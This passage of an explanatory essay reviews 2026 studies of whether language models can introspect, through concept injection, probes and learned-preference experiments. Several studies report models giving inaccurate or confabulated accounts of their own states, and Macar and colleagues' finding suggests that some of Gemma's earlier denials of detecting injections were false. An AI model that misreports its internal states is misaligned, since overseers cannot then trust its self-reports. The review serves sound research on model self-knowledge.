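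In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". It did much worse when nobody had explained the experiment to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two answers in 50 suggested that it had recognised the concept.

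Lindsey admits that he has not directly shown that models represent their own states. His indirect evidence relies on asking the model whether it detects anything, because an injection that only gave it an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself make it answer "yes". The injections might have made the model more likely to say yes to everything, so he also tried them with unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes any more often.

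Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the altered questionnaires of the choice-blindness studies. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread earlier, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier internal state.

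### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models and assessed detection and naming separately.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
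| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected the injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

(The first two rows leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce.)

When the models guessed wrong, they mostly named common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had registered what the concept was, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. A model injected with "justice", for example, might have guessed "law". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model first detects that something is odd, and that when it then names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept anyway. In line with this, Qwen, the only model they tested this way, named the right concept much less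 often if the injection stopped before the model began to answer. They compare this pattern of real detection followed by an invented explanation to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Even the detection rates are probably too high. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At one of the layers where its answers to the two questions differed, it still answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts, so it seems to detect some of them. But injections also seem to make the model more likely to answer yes to strange questions, which Lindsey's ordinary questions would not have revealed.

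Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in its later layers make it answer no when asked whether it detects an injected concept. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the later ones, allowing the model to answer yes. Naming the concept depends largely on separate parts of the model. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's division between detecting an injection and identifying its content, although different concepts activate different early features, so detection depends somewhat on which concept the researchers inject.

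A few results suggest that some models can, to some extent, identify the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that also take images, Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than the injection alone would explain, and gave three false alarms in 972 trials. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gave to nine possible concepts carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, where identifying it every time would take about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection raises the probability of its own concept whether or not the model recognises anything.

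A model that could detect an injection but not say what it is about would have a poor sort of self-knowledge. The manager knows what she believes, namely that the candidate would be weak. The model is more like someone who senses that something is bothering her but has no idea what.

### Unusual states and unusual prompts

Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect injections as such. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting only that its state is unusual. They added trials without injections, in which the prompt instead described the model as obsessed with some concept and wanting to relate everything to it. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When they could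 also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still could not tell these trials from injection trials.

This is good evidence that these models don't track interventions on their activations. It is weaker evidence that they don't monitor their states at all, as Singh and colleagues recognise. Someone can know that a tune is going round in her head without knowing whether she has just heard it on the radio. Similarly, a model told that it is obsessed with bread is probably in an unusual state. If it attributes that state to an injection, it is wrong about the state's origin, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment were wrong only about what had influenced them.

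Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed and presented as evidence that models can introspect on their beliefs. In the test, the prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome.

1. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was represented across the model's layers.
2. They used these measurements to sort the cases into three groups.
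3. They showed the model 30 cases labelled with their groups, and asked it to label new ones.

The models did this with some success. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them any further. The classifiers did as well as the models or better. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.48 and a classifier 0.57. The comparison was uneven because the classifiers could learn from many more than 30 examples, and it does not prove that the models used the same clues. Still, the test cannot show that a model examines its beliefs if the names alone are enough to pass it. Perhaps models hold on more firmly to what they have learned about famous places, in which case a good guess about how famous a place is would be enough to pass.

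Other positive results have weakened in the same way. Li Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could predict labels derived from their own activations and could control those activations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels so they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to what a model would achieve by always giving the same answer. Aoki and colleagues asked models to repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. After 50 rounds of feedback, any effects were small and inconsistent.

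### Information that a model does not report

A model may also contain information about its own state that it does not use when asked. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight fairly small open-weight models and asked whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. Yet a "probe", a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the changes 75% and 95.8% of the time in the two models where Ferrara tried one. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same for injected "pain" states, which changed a model's behaviour, though the model reported them hardly more often than in matched control trials.

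Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion, so size may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers also made different changes and asked different questions. In any case, a system can contain information that does not appear in its reports. The manager's brain must have registered the candidate's resemblance to someone else, since the resemblance affected her, but she could not tell her colleague about it.

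A model can correctly report a change in its internal states without having a general ability to introspect. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which it was. OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, while a probe was correct 99.1% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy for later parts of the network to detect, so a model could answer this question and still be unable to report anything else about itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change. This is evidence that such reports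 are grounded in the model's internal states, but not that the model can report on other aspects of those states.

### Preferences learned from examples

These experiments all concern states that researchers imposed on a model from outside. *Self-Interpretability* comes closer to ordinary self-knowledge, because the model acquired its states by learning. The researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for five attributes, so that Macbeth, for instance, might strongly prefer flats with low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights. Afterwards, in a separate session, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth.

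The weights the models reported correlated with those that best explained their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have relied on common sense, because the weights were random and the same models without the training gave reports almost unrelated to the weights (0.10 and −0.01). They also could not have watched themselves choose, as Morris and colleagues' observers watched the deciders, because they reported the weights in sessions that did not include their choices.

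Next the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters. The models' reports for the other half improved to 0.74 and 0.75. Their reports of preferences they hadn't been trained to have also became more accurate, rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

*Self-Interpretability* does not claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught them to describe themselves that way, without any link between their choices and their self-descriptions when they answer. The reports would then be faithful but not grounded.

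### A test for grounded reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They trained Qwen3-32B on characters' choices in the same way and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the characters' weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. So the model could act on the preferences before it could report them accurately.

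Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the model. They took the early and late versions and trained a small add-on to each, so that it learned the choices of one new character. They kept 32 pairs of add-ons in which both versions chose well but only the late one reported accurately. For each part of an add-on, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and, separately, how much it contributed to its reports. Finally they measured how similar the two sets of scores were. An invented example with three parts shows how this works:

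| Part of the add-on | Contribution to choices | Contribution to reports, model X | Contribution to reports, model Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Similarity to the choice scores | | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Model X uses mostly the same part to choose and to report, so changing that part would probably alter both its choices and its reports. Model Y uses a different part to report than to choose, though its reports might be just as accurate.

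In the real models, the average similarity was 0.34 for those that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. In the accurate models, the add-on contributed most to both choices and reports at layer 38. In the others, it also contributed most to reports at layer 38, but to choices at layer 49. Perhaps these models reported inaccurately because they stored the preferences in layers too late for the parts that produce words to use them. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the early layers of a smaller model that normally reported badly. Its reports became much more accurate.

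They also checked the scores by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the add-on's effect on the other task this reproduced. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to reproduce the same share of that effect. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's report about what guides its choices can come from whatever actually guides them.

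The setting is very narrow, though, since the preferences are simple sums of five weights. The method also distinguishes only between groups of models, not individual ones. Some accurate models scored as low as the inaccurate ones, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded. All the accurate models in this comparison came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some of the gap in scores may reflect other changes during training.

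It is also unclear whether these reports are about the model itself. The preferences belong to characters such as Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. A model might learn that Samsa hates noise, then use that fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about how it chose. That would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because the model would be representing Samsa and not its own state. It looks more like Byrne's method, in which a person learns about herself by considering something else. But Byrne's method ends with the person attributing a state to herself, and it is hard to tell whether the model does this or only describes Samsa.

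### Words learned from people

A more general objection is that models learned to talk about minds from text in which people describe their own, so they would describe inner states fluently whether or not they had any access to their own. Lindsey accepts that training gives models a "playbook" for acting introspective. He suspects that even when Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept, it made up details such as how intense the thought was.

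In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where some of these statements come from, using small models whose training texts are public. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the general text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations their developers chose later. When Šekrst left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models largely went back to describing themselves as they had before that later training. Šekrst concludes that a statement is evidence about a model's inner state only if it is about that model and depends on that state. Trained denials are therefore no better evidence than trained claims to be conscious.

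If a test asks about a state that people don't have, models have no human reports to imitate, which is partly why Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature. This does not answer the objection very well, because models have read about temperature in language models, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that models apply this general knowledge to the text in front of them.

Tests work better when the experimenter chooses the state at random. A model could not have learned from text written beforehand which of 50 concepts Lindsey was about to inject, or that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. If its reports still match the state, and an outsider could not have worked them out from the prompt, imitation may explain their wording but not their accuracy.

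Macar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After training on vast amounts of human writing, but before its later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on human writing was apparently enough to make the models claim to detect injected thoughts, but not to make those claims depend on whether there was one. Later training can also hide an ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%, so some of its earlier denials had evidently been false.

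People also learn to talk about their minds from others. The manager learned the word "believe" as a child, along with ideas about what beliefs are and how people form them. Her report that she believes the candidate would be weak can still be grounded if her belief is what now leads her to say so. The objection is a good reason to distrust a model's unprompted remarks about its feelings, since nothing in a conversation shows what those remarks depend on. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a report that changes when researchers change the state it describes.
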